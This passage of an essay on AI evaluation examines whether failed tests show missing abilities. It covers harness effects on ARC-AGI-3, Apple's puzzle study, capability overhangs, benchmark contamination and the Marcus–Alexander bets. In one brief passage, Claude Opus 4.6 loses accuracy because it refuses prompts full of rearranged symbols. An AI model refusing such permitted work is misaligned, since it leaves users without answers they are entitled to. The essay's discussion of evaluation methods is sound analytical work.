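Jaggedness also appears within a single job. OpenAI's agents were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing inference code, though a researcher may do both in the same week. People adapt by changing what they ask for. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra highly useful when he can frame a problem so that solving it doesn't require wisdom.

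## Does a failed test show that the ability is missing?

The second step of the argument against a sudden jump is to infer from a failed test that the model lacks an ability needed for general intelligence. But the model may have failed because of a flaw in the prompt, the harness or the test.

### How an able model can fail

A model can fail a test because of how it was prompted, even if it has the ability. In July 2020, the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a mix of sensible and absurd questions. When he asked how many eyes a blade of grass has, GPT-3 answered one. It seemed unable to tell sense from nonsense. But GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and after a series of serious questions and answers, the most likely continuation was another serious answer. When Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, added an instruction to answer nonsense questions with "yo be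 real", GPT-3 gave that reply to many of them.

Splitting text into tokens can also hide information the model needs. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" usually does better if the user types the word with spaces between the letters, because each letter then becomes a separate token.

Some failures happen because the model does too little calculation before it answers. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that must answer at once is like a person doing long division without paper. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a critique of AI benchmarks, describes an experiment with Meta's Llama model. Llama's accuracy on an arithmetic task rose from 79% to 95% when researchers trained it with written-out steps, and was still 94% when they replaced the steps with meaningless filler. Fodor takes this as a sign that the content of the reasoning hardly mattered.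 The result also suggests that many of the original errors came from answering too soon, since filler adds calculation but no information.

Missing tools have a similar effect. To multiply two twenty-digit numbers in text, a model must get hundreds of small steps right. If it can run Python, it needs only one line of code.

The harness can cause failures even when it offers the right tools. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's model Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let the model change the arms' speed and send several commands without needing a new AI response for each one. The same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but chance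 alone would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time.

Better controls may not fix every robot failure. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid robot, none of nine leading models got a single piece of laundry into a washing machine, even with five practice runs per task. The models had persistent trouble grasping objects.

Finally, the test can be wrong. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models change code to resolve 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects, and automated tests check whether each change works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model that always wrote correct code could score as low as 84% on the benchmark. OpenAI also found such tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

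### Presence and absence

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, wrote in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020) that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", where sampling means getting an output from a model. He had found that, once he rewrote the prompt, GPT-3 could often do things that critics said it couldn't. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had earlier said something similar about software, that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

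One good answer is enough to show that some prompt works, but a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, and nobody can try them all. Researchers therefore distinguish testing a model from elicitation, which means getting its best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or light training.

A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, but it is some evidence. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a model has an ability, and that one serious attempt would reveal the ability 60% of the time if the model had it. One failed attempt lowers the 50% to 29%, and five independent failures lower it to 1%. But attempts are seldom independent. Five prompts run in a harness that deletes the model's notes all share that fault, so failures are much stronger evidence once other people have also failed with different harnesses, tools and training.

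Gwern's claim about presence is also too strong if taken literally, because a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question or repeat an answer from its training data.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. The games involve no language or outside knowledge. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

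*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's September 2026 tests of the model on games that had not been made public, using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material available to the model. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations by compaction, replacing older material with a condensed version.

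| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. It made a large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the adapter. Strangely, the model did worse with the Standard harness at low effort than at none. With the adapter, Astra at its lowest setting beat the best Standard result by 34 points. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

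Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why the harness mattered so much, using the poor play of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It could see past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

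OpenAI has a commercial interest in a high score, but the foundation's own runs with Astra later showed an even larger gain in points. The 38.3% score may also be less bad than it sounds, because OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, even though people can solve every game.

ARC Prize defended its approach by saying that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's 62.7% is therefore the figure to compare with other models' scores, such as Sol's 7.8% on the same harness. Many reports mistakenly compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the site's own launch coverage did the same. The 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do with the features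 OpenAI built for it.

Astra's 99.9% score shows that it can infer the rules of these games and plan. Its 62.7% score with the Standard harness still matters, because deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with that harness. But a person who forgot their reasoning as they played and had only their own notes would also play badly, and that wouldn't show that they couldn't reason.

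The harness explains only part of Sol's low score. Even with both settings on, Sol scored far below Astra with the adapter. Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol when both used the Standard harness, so the harness cannot explain that difference. Anyone who had treated Sol's 7.8% in July as a measure of how far AI was from learning new games would have been wrong about both what Sol could do and how soon a better model would come.

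Close study of the failures did not prevent the first mistake. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning to find where the models went wrong. This comparison can show that a model lost track of the rules, but not whether it would have kept track of them with a better memory. Testing that requires changing the memory and running the game again.

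Tools and memory don't always help. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a version of the OpenClaw agent software with both scored only 5.2% on the public games in May, while another entry that month scored 63.1%. The paper that introduced the benchmark reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when given a harness designed around a few public games, went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A harness can supply missing memory, but it can also build in knowledge of particular games, and a model that relies on that knowledge has not worked out the game for itself.

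### Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent case for inferring a missing ability from failure is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, swapping checkers along a line, a river crossing, and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move. The researchers found that giving the models the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, and Bouchard relied on this finding.

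Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, even though it had room for more.

Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, sees this as confirming what he has argued since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. The Tower of Hanoi is a striking example because the AI pioneer Herbert Simon solved it with a program in 1957. Claude solved the puzzle less than 80% of the time with seven discs and almost never with eight. Marcus thinks a system that cannot solve a problem first-year students routinely write programs for has only a remote chance of becoming AGI.

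Critics soon raised an objection about length. To move N discs, a player must move N−1 discs out of the way, move the largest, and then move the N−1 discs back on top. If M(N) is the number of moves,

M(N) = 2 × M(N−1) + 1 = 2^N − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes 127 moves with seven discs, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. In Apple's format each move used about ten tokens, and the models could write between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, including their reasoning. So no model could write out a solution for fourteen discs or more, however well it understood the puzzle.

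This objection explains the failures on the largest towers but not those at around eight discs, where the collapse began. An eight-disc solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, far below the token limit.

Occasional slips don't fully explain the drop either. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so if a model makes mistakes at a steady rate, its success rate at eight should be about the square of its rate at seven. A success rate of 80% at seven discs would fall to 64% at eight and 17% at ten. Claude's rate fell much more steeply, to almost nothing at eight.

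A likely reason for the sudden collapse is that the model changed its approach. People who reran the prompts found that above about seven discs, Claude stopped working through the moves, stated the general procedure and then wrote out an answer. If so, the collapse partly reflects how its training encouraged it to handle tedious problems. That would still be a failure for anyone who needed the full list of moves, but different training could change this behaviour without giving the model any new understanding.

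Another objection is that Apple's study counted models as failing puzzles that have no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Some of the larger versions, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, cannot be solved. This is a clear error in the test, but it does not affect the version with three pairs, which takes only eleven crossings. Claude failed that version too, although it could solve a five-disc tower in 31 moves. Neither output limits nor accumulated small mistakes can explain this. The model may have been following a better-known puzzle with slightly different rules, which is the kind of reliance on familiar cases that Marcus describes.

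A third response was to let the models write a program. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, with Claude Opus listed as co-author, reported that several models could write a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs. Lawsen later said that the piece had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but this result is easy to believe. It also explains why giving the models the procedure did not help, since they already knew it and had trouble only carrying it out. Marcus replies that even in the best case the models rely on conventional code to make up for their weaknesses, and that they don't do so reliably. But relying on code is a weakness only if one wants to know what the network can do alone.

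However, the program is weak evidence of reasoning. As Marcus notes, code for this puzzle is all over the internet, so a model could reproduce it from memory. Lawsen's result shows that the models could get the answer, but not whether they could do so for a puzzle nobody had written about.

Marcus concedes that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. He replies that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and that there is no excuse for a machine with gigabytes of memory to fail. This is a reasonable standard for a machine trusted with important work. But failing to meet it is weak evidence about timing, because a system could speed up AI research even if it couldn't list the puzzle's 255 moves by hand.

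The objections leave a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. In mid-2025, leading models could not reliably carry out a long procedure in text without tools, and they failed at least one short puzzle for reasons nobody has clearly established. Their success on small versions of a task also poorly predicted their success on larger ones.

### How an overhang could release a jump

Researchers use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that a model has but nobody has yet drawn out. An overhang could lead to a sudden jump because a new harness can spread within days. Suppose a widely used model could carry out month-long projects if it had a better way to store what it learns. If somebody published such a method, every user could have the new ability almost at once, without a new training run or new computers.

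Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first attempt to measure such gains in a common unit. They covered tools, prompting, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and light training on better data. For each method, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model with a new tool performs as well as one trained with five times the computing power, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some above 20. Light training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

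These figures give a rough idea of the size of a possible jump. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At a factor of 4.5, a fivefold gain equals about 13 months of that growth, and a 20-fold gain equals about two years. The gains equal less time in overall progress, because better training methods were also improving the models.

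However, the 2023 estimates came from published results rather than new experiments. Each method's gain also applies only to the task it was measured on. A calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as a huge increase in training would, but not help it write a letter. The gains from different methods also can't be freely multiplied together, because two methods may fix the same weakness.

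Measurements from 2026 show that large gains in scores still occur. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a verified score of 30.16% for that model on ARC-AGI-3, then the highest of any model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* later reported 99.95% for the same model with the group's open-source harness. Strands Agents was advertising its own product, so its report deserves less trust than a verified result. But according to TNW, Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. If these reports are right, Opus 5 already had nearly everything it needed to complete the benchmark when it failed most of it in July.

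Most of that apparently dramatic overhang may have come from how the model was tested. OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. When the company turned them on for ARC-AGI-3, the score tripled, but its customers gained nothing new. The gap that matters for a real-world jump is between the best harness people already use and the best one possible. Nobody can measure that gap in advance, because nobody knows the best possible harness.

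Competition probably keeps the gap small for popular tasks such as programming, where thousands of developers look for improvements and release them as they find them. A large gap is more plausible where few people have tried hard, as with robot controls. Closing such a gap could easily cause a jump in the score on one task. A jump in general ability would require an improvement that helps with many unrelated tasks, as a much better long-term memory might.

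### Passing without a general ability

Passing a test doesn't prove a general ability either. Fodor points out that practice on an intelligence test raises a person's score but makes it a worse predictor of their performance on anything else. Developers can fit a model to a test far more thoroughly than any tutor can prepare a student.

The simplest way for a test to overstate a model's ability is for its questions to end up in the training data. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of a fixed, public set of physics questions, but 26% of new ones generated by software. Unless the new questions were harder, much of the higher score came from familiarity with the public ones.

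A model can also pass new questions for the wrong reasons. In one experiment that Fodor describes, researchers trained an older language model, BERT, on logic problems. It scored almost perfectly on new problems generated the same way. When the researchers generated the same kind of problem by a slightly different method, its score fell sharply, and on the harder problems it did little better than guessing. BERT had learned statistical patterns produced by the way the researchers generated the problems, rather than the logic.

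Results on planning tests call for similar caution. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) discusses Blocksworld, a test in which a model plans how to rearrange coloured blocks. GPT-4 solved at most 35.6% of the problems, compared with 78% for people without special training. When researchers replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones but kept the structure, GPT-4's success rate without an example fell to zero. Much of its original score therefore depended on familiar wording. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues infer that language models extrapolate from their training data and lack advanced human-like reasoning.

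The evidence supports that conclusion for GPT-4 better than for language models in general. In September 2024, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, who had devised the disguised version, found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 52.8% of such problems, compared with 97.8% of the ordinary ones. The wording still mattered, but the model no longer failed completely. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues count a success as advanced reasoning only if neither memory nor extrapolation from the prompt can explain it. They would need an equally demanding standard for failures, but several of the results they cite come from weak models whose abilities nobody had tried hard to elicit.

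Fodor reports that reordering the answers in a multiple-choice test could shift accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. If so, a low score is as doubtful as a high one. Most of his examples concern models from before 2025, and one suggests improvement. Irrelevant information in arithmetic problems lowered some models' scores by up to 65 points, but lowered o1-preview's by 17. He doubted that reasoning models had solved the underlying problem and asked for independent tests on novel problems. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games come close to what he wanted, and memorisation doesn't easily explain them.

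Even so, success at those games is limited evidence of general ability. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. The foundation had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on a general index covering many kinds of task, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An eightfold gain on one test had therefore not produced a comparable gain on a broad set of others, although the index may have been too easy to show a difference, since Artificial Analysis released a harder version the next day.

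Outside help can also change what a pass means. In Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, a small Google model scored 37.33 on public ARC-AGI-3 games without help and 96.42 with notes written by a stronger model. A model with a guide to the game is no longer discovering the rules, which is what the benchmark's designers meant to test. The notes may still be a good way to save money, which is how Agno, a maker of software for agents, presents them.

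The audits of SWE-bench found both mistakes in the same benchmarks. OpenAI found that some tests reject correct code and that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Together, these faults can give the less capable programmer a higher score on a problem. Suppose a test requires a particular function name that the problem never mentions. A model that solves the problem properly but chooses another name will fail, while one that has memorized the published solution will pass.

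## How long have earlier failures lasted?

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, with a list of simple questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. GPT-2 answered that two trophies plus another made five, that four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies, and that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

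The third step of the argument against a sudden jump is that AI gains missing abilities slowly. Marcus's questions are a useful test of this claim because others later asked newer models the same ones.

### Marcus's questions, two years later

GPT-3 followed in 2020. In August of that year, Marcus and Ernest Davis published a second set of failures in MIT Technology Review. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

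In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander typed many of these prompts into a newer version of GPT-3 and published the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The newer model got between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. On six prompts that the first GPT-3 had failed, Alexander gave the newer model four and a half points. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers. In the newer model's answer, the lawyer still went to court in a bathing suit, but recognised that it was a bad idea. Alexander also tried a similar question alongside each original to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

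Alexander saw a cycle in which somebody shows that a model fails at trivial tasks and says they need true intelligence, a bigger model then does them, and critics find slightly less trivial tasks. He wrote that each of Marcus's examples gets corrected within a year or two. His own grading supports this claim a little less well, since two to four of GPT-2's nine failures remained after 29 months, though he thought some of the "wrong" answers were reasonable. He also granted that none of this proved Marcus wrong, because a new version of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could fix every complaint about the old one without being intelligent.

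Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that later models had fixed some of the examples but none of the general problems, such as reasoning about physical objects or keeping track of people. He also relayed Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the new model had started to get wrong. When Davis went through the full set, he found fewer absurd answers and some new correct ones, but also some answers that had become worse.

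The original records support Davis. Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list all 157 of their tests, most of them run at two levels of randomness in word choice. When a dining table wouldn't fit through a doorway, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half at one setting and, sensibly, taking the table apart at the other. It also both passed and failed a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. Alexander counted both prompts among the four that the newer model had clearly fixed, although GPT-3 could already get them right some of the time. The grape juice prompt is better evidence of progress, because GPT-3 got it wrong at both settings.

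The original tests also have a selection problem. Marcus and Davis designed their questions to be hard and threw out those that a game running on some version of GPT-3 had answered sensibly. They therefore call their totals (71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers) "essentially meaningless". A collection of failures can show that a model makes certain mistakes, but not how often it makes them.

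### The bet on image composition

Alexander made a similar prediction about pictures. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator in 2022, usually drew the right things but combined them wrongly. If a prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, which means combining parts as a description specifies. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A reader called Vitor thought they showed that these systems lacked something fundamental, and bet $100 against him.

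Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator available would get ten tries at each of five prompts, one of which asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern, who writes about AI, would settle any disagreement.

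| Date | Image generator | Prompts right, out of 5 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Alexander claimed victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Many readers objected. Surge AI, a company that hires people to rate the output of AI systems, then showed the pictures to ten raters, and only the prompt about a cat in a top hat clearly passed. In a blind comparison, the company's raters preferred DALL-E 2's pictures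 to Imagen's on two of the five prompts. Much of the progress Alexander saw in those three months therefore came from lenient grading, and he agreed to wait.

Judges still disagreed in late 2024. The post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave the model four out of five, one more than Alexander did. By June 2025, ChatGPT had got all five prompts right on its first try at each, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

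The failure had lasted about three years, so Vitor was wrong about the deadline and Alexander's "few months" was far too short. The improvement also depended on a change of method, not just on size. OpenAI now generated pictures within the language model itself instead of with a separate program.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that companies can train a model on any prompt that has been public for three years, so success on that prompt doesn't show a general ability. He asked the same generator for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such failures in under an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander had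 also found that a prompt involving a fox, a newspaper, a basketball and a raven with a key was too hard for the generator.

Marcus's evidence included poor scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that partly tests compositionality. A year later, the best score was 92.5%. AI-generated pictures have improved too. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted one by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. That arrangement is harder than any in the bet, but a single picture that somebody chose to share does not show how often the model succeeds. Marcus's prediction still has more than a year left.

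### The lifetimes of hard benchmarks

Benchmarks are better evidence than a few prompts on a blog because they have more questions and a fixed way of scoring them. The table covers four benchmarks that were very hard for the best models available when each was released. SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many academic subjects.

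| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between | Did the tasks change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96% (October 2023) | 80.9% (November 2025) | 25 months | Yes, to the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 14 months | No |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months | Yes, from 50 problems to a corrected set of 43 |
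| Humanity's Last Exam | about 9% (January 2025) | 44.4% (February 2026) | 13 months | Yes, from about 3,000 questions to 2,500 |

The SWE-bench row exaggerates how much the models themselves improved. The original benchmark had 2,294 problems, and SWE-bench Verified leaves out many that human reviewers found unclear or unfair. The model in the first test was also given only some of the project's files and had to write the repair in one attempt, whereas later models had agent harnesses that let them search the code and run it. OpenAI's audit also found faults in the tests, which makes the later score harder to interpret.

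The change to FrontierMath matters less. A score of 97.6% on 43 problems means 42 were solved, which is 84% of the original 50 even if the seven missing problems are counted as failures. Some early answers may have been correct but marked wrong, so the true starting point could have been higher than 5%. But such errors could not explain most of the rise.

Models improved more slowly on Humanity's Last Exam. Thirteen months after its release, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still got more than half of it wrong without tools. Knowledge of obscure facts helps on the exam, and a model can't work out such facts by reasoning for longer.

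These lifetimes are a biased sample, because people who build benchmarks look for questions that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam tested candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. A low first score is therefore partly a result of this selection, and is little evidence of how the models would do on questions chosen in some other way. Some of the later rise would happen even without progress, because a model can pass some questions on a second try that it failed on the first, as GPT-3 could with a few of its old failures.

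Publishing a benchmark gives developers a target. They can write thousands of similar problems, train models on them with reinforcement learning and check the results every day. Almost nobody does this for a task that has no score. Benchmarks tend to start with the tasks models do worst and end up among those they do best. How long a benchmark lasts therefore shows how fast AI improves at tasks that many capable people are trying to make it do. Abilities that nobody has found a way to test may improve much more slowly.

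Even with these allowances, the record of earlier failures counts against the third step as Bouchard and others use it. If a failure on a hard benchmark usually lasts between one and two years, the best models could fail it today whether or not a jump is coming within two years. The likelihood ratio of such a failure is therefore close to 1, so it is little evidence either way.

### Are developers only patching the examples?

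The strongest defence of the third step is that developers fix failures one at a time, while the models still lack the general ability that would have prevented them. Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker have both made versions of this argument, but Kaj Sotala makes it most carefully in a forum post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025). The post collects mistakes that seem strange given what else the models can do.

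In one test, Sotala gave several models a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a three-by-three grid and asked for the smallest number of moves that would reach a target arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves, and pieces vanished from its diagrams and came back. GPT-4.5 said it had considered the puzzle carefully and gave the minimum as 30. The correct answer is 15, and no shorter solution can exist because the pieces must travel a total of 15 squares. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable search procedure, then wrote and ran a program that found the right answer.

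Other failures came from writing fiction. Sotala invented two federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, and Claude suggested that they pose as health inspectors, although they had the legal authority to walk in. In another failure, a character left her jacket in a closet but later touched an object in its pocket. Sotala suspects that the models apply a familiar pattern without checking whether it fits. The models could often correct the mistake as soon as somebody pointed it out.

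Sotala expected AI companies to fix these examples, perhaps as soon as they read about them, and wrote that later success on all of them would be no evidence at all that the models were nearer to AGI. Treating a failure as strong evidence while dismissing a later success is consistent if publishing the examples changes what a success shows. A success before the post appeared would have been some evidence of how well the models generalise, but a later one could have come from a company training for the examples.

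A sceptic could use the same excuse forever. Sotala avoids this by stating that this approach would seem more likely to lead to AGI if larger models again began to generalise better at the rate they once had. Sotala was also about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the post's conclusion. A commenter argued that long reasoning might lead models to check their own work routinely. Sotala then listed several simple checks that would catch most of the mistakes in the post, and lowered the 70% estimate to at most 30%. Other readers reported that OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini-high could already solve the sliding puzzle, and that o1 did so by writing a search program.

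When a reader compared the post to Marcus's lists, Sotala replied that if someone claims language models will never solve a particular puzzle, it is easy to refute them by training a model to solve it. Sotala's own claim was that models would keep showing puzzling weaknesses at important tasks nobody had trained them for.

The patching objection is harder to test, because a determined critic can nearly always find some failure. Suppose one model fails one easy question in ten and its successor fails one in a hundred. A critic who tries 100 questions is almost certain to find a failure in the first model and still has a 63% chance of finding one in the second, even though the second fails a tenth as often. A better test would be to write a fixed number of new questions after the model's training has ended, give them to people as well, and report every result. The patching objection would be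 right if the failure rate on such questions stayed level while benchmark scores rose, and much weaker if the failure rate fell as scores rose.

### Changing the question

An easier way to look for patches is to change details that shouldn't affect whether a model can answer a question, as researchers did when they disguised the Blocksworld problems.

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on a very short problem. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and ran each one 60 times with each type of prompt. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother.

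The researchers then changed only the final question. Models did well when asked how many siblings Alice had, or how many girls there were in total, a question with the same answer as the original. So they could read the sentence, see that Alice was a girl and add one. Asking them to think carefully, or to check their answers, did not remove the swings in accuracy. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning was fragile. They don't conclude that the models could not reason at all, because most of the correct answers came with correct reasoning.

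The accuracy of early reasoning models, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also varied widely between versions of the problem. In June 2025, *OpenThoughts* (2025) repeated the test on smaller models trained on the written reasoning of stronger ones. They did much better than ordinary language models, but their success still depended on which numbers the problem used. That October, *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reported that eleven leading models often answered slightly altered versions of well-known puzzles with the reasoning for the originals. Some had polished solutions that worked only for the originals, as one would expect from a patch.

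Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the form of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller models that anyone can download lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to lose 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer prompts full of rearranged symbols.

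*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what short programs would do. GPT-5.2 got 99.12% right on a public benchmark, but its accuracy fell by about a fifth when the researchers kept the programs and changed their inputs. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the altered inputs than on the originals.

Anyone who saw only GPT-5.2's first score would have badly overestimated the model, so the patching objection was right about at least one leading model in 2026. Gemini's result counts against a stronger version of the objection, that language models are inherently fragile. If one language model can lose a fifth of its accuracy when the inputs change and another can lose none, the weakness depends on how developers build and train them.

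Sotala could reply that mathematics and program execution are checkable tasks, where models were always likely to improve. Developers can also generate millions of altered questions and train models on them. But a model trained to answer every version of a problem correctly, including versions nobody has written yet, is hard to distinguish from one that can solve the problem. Sotala could still argue that such training might have to happen separately for each kind of problem. That would slow progress on unusual tasks and make a jump in general ability less likely than a series of jumps on particular tasks.

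### Failures that have lasted

Some weaknesses have persisted through every generation of models so far, though usually in a milder form. One is the tendency to treat an altered question as the familiar one it resembles. *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on riddles and altered riddles, and found that the models responded more to how a problem looked than to what it required. None of them used a reasoning mode, however, so the result mainly shows what they do when they answer immediately.

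Models also still follow misleading suggestions. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested recent models in multi-turn scientific conversations. Claude Opus 5 and others became less accurate when the user confused correlation with causation or steered them towards a wrong line of reasoning. Sotala saw the same weakness in 2025, when Claude called a character's behaviour realistic or unrealistic depending on which answer the question seemed to suggest.

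In 2020, Marcus listed coping with typos among GPT-2's strengths, but *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points when it reasoned before answering, the largest drop among the leading systems in the study. The tasks differed, because GPT-2 only had to continue a misspelled sentence plausibly, while GPT-5.4 had to get the answer right. Accuracy fell most on school arithmetic problems, and longer reasoning seems to have built on the misreading instead of correcting it.

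Counting is unreliable as well. Some months after writing the post, Sotala asked Claude Opus 4 whether a coach's messages stayed within a ten-sentence limit. It repeatedly marked messages as breaking the rule because they had fewer than ten sentences.

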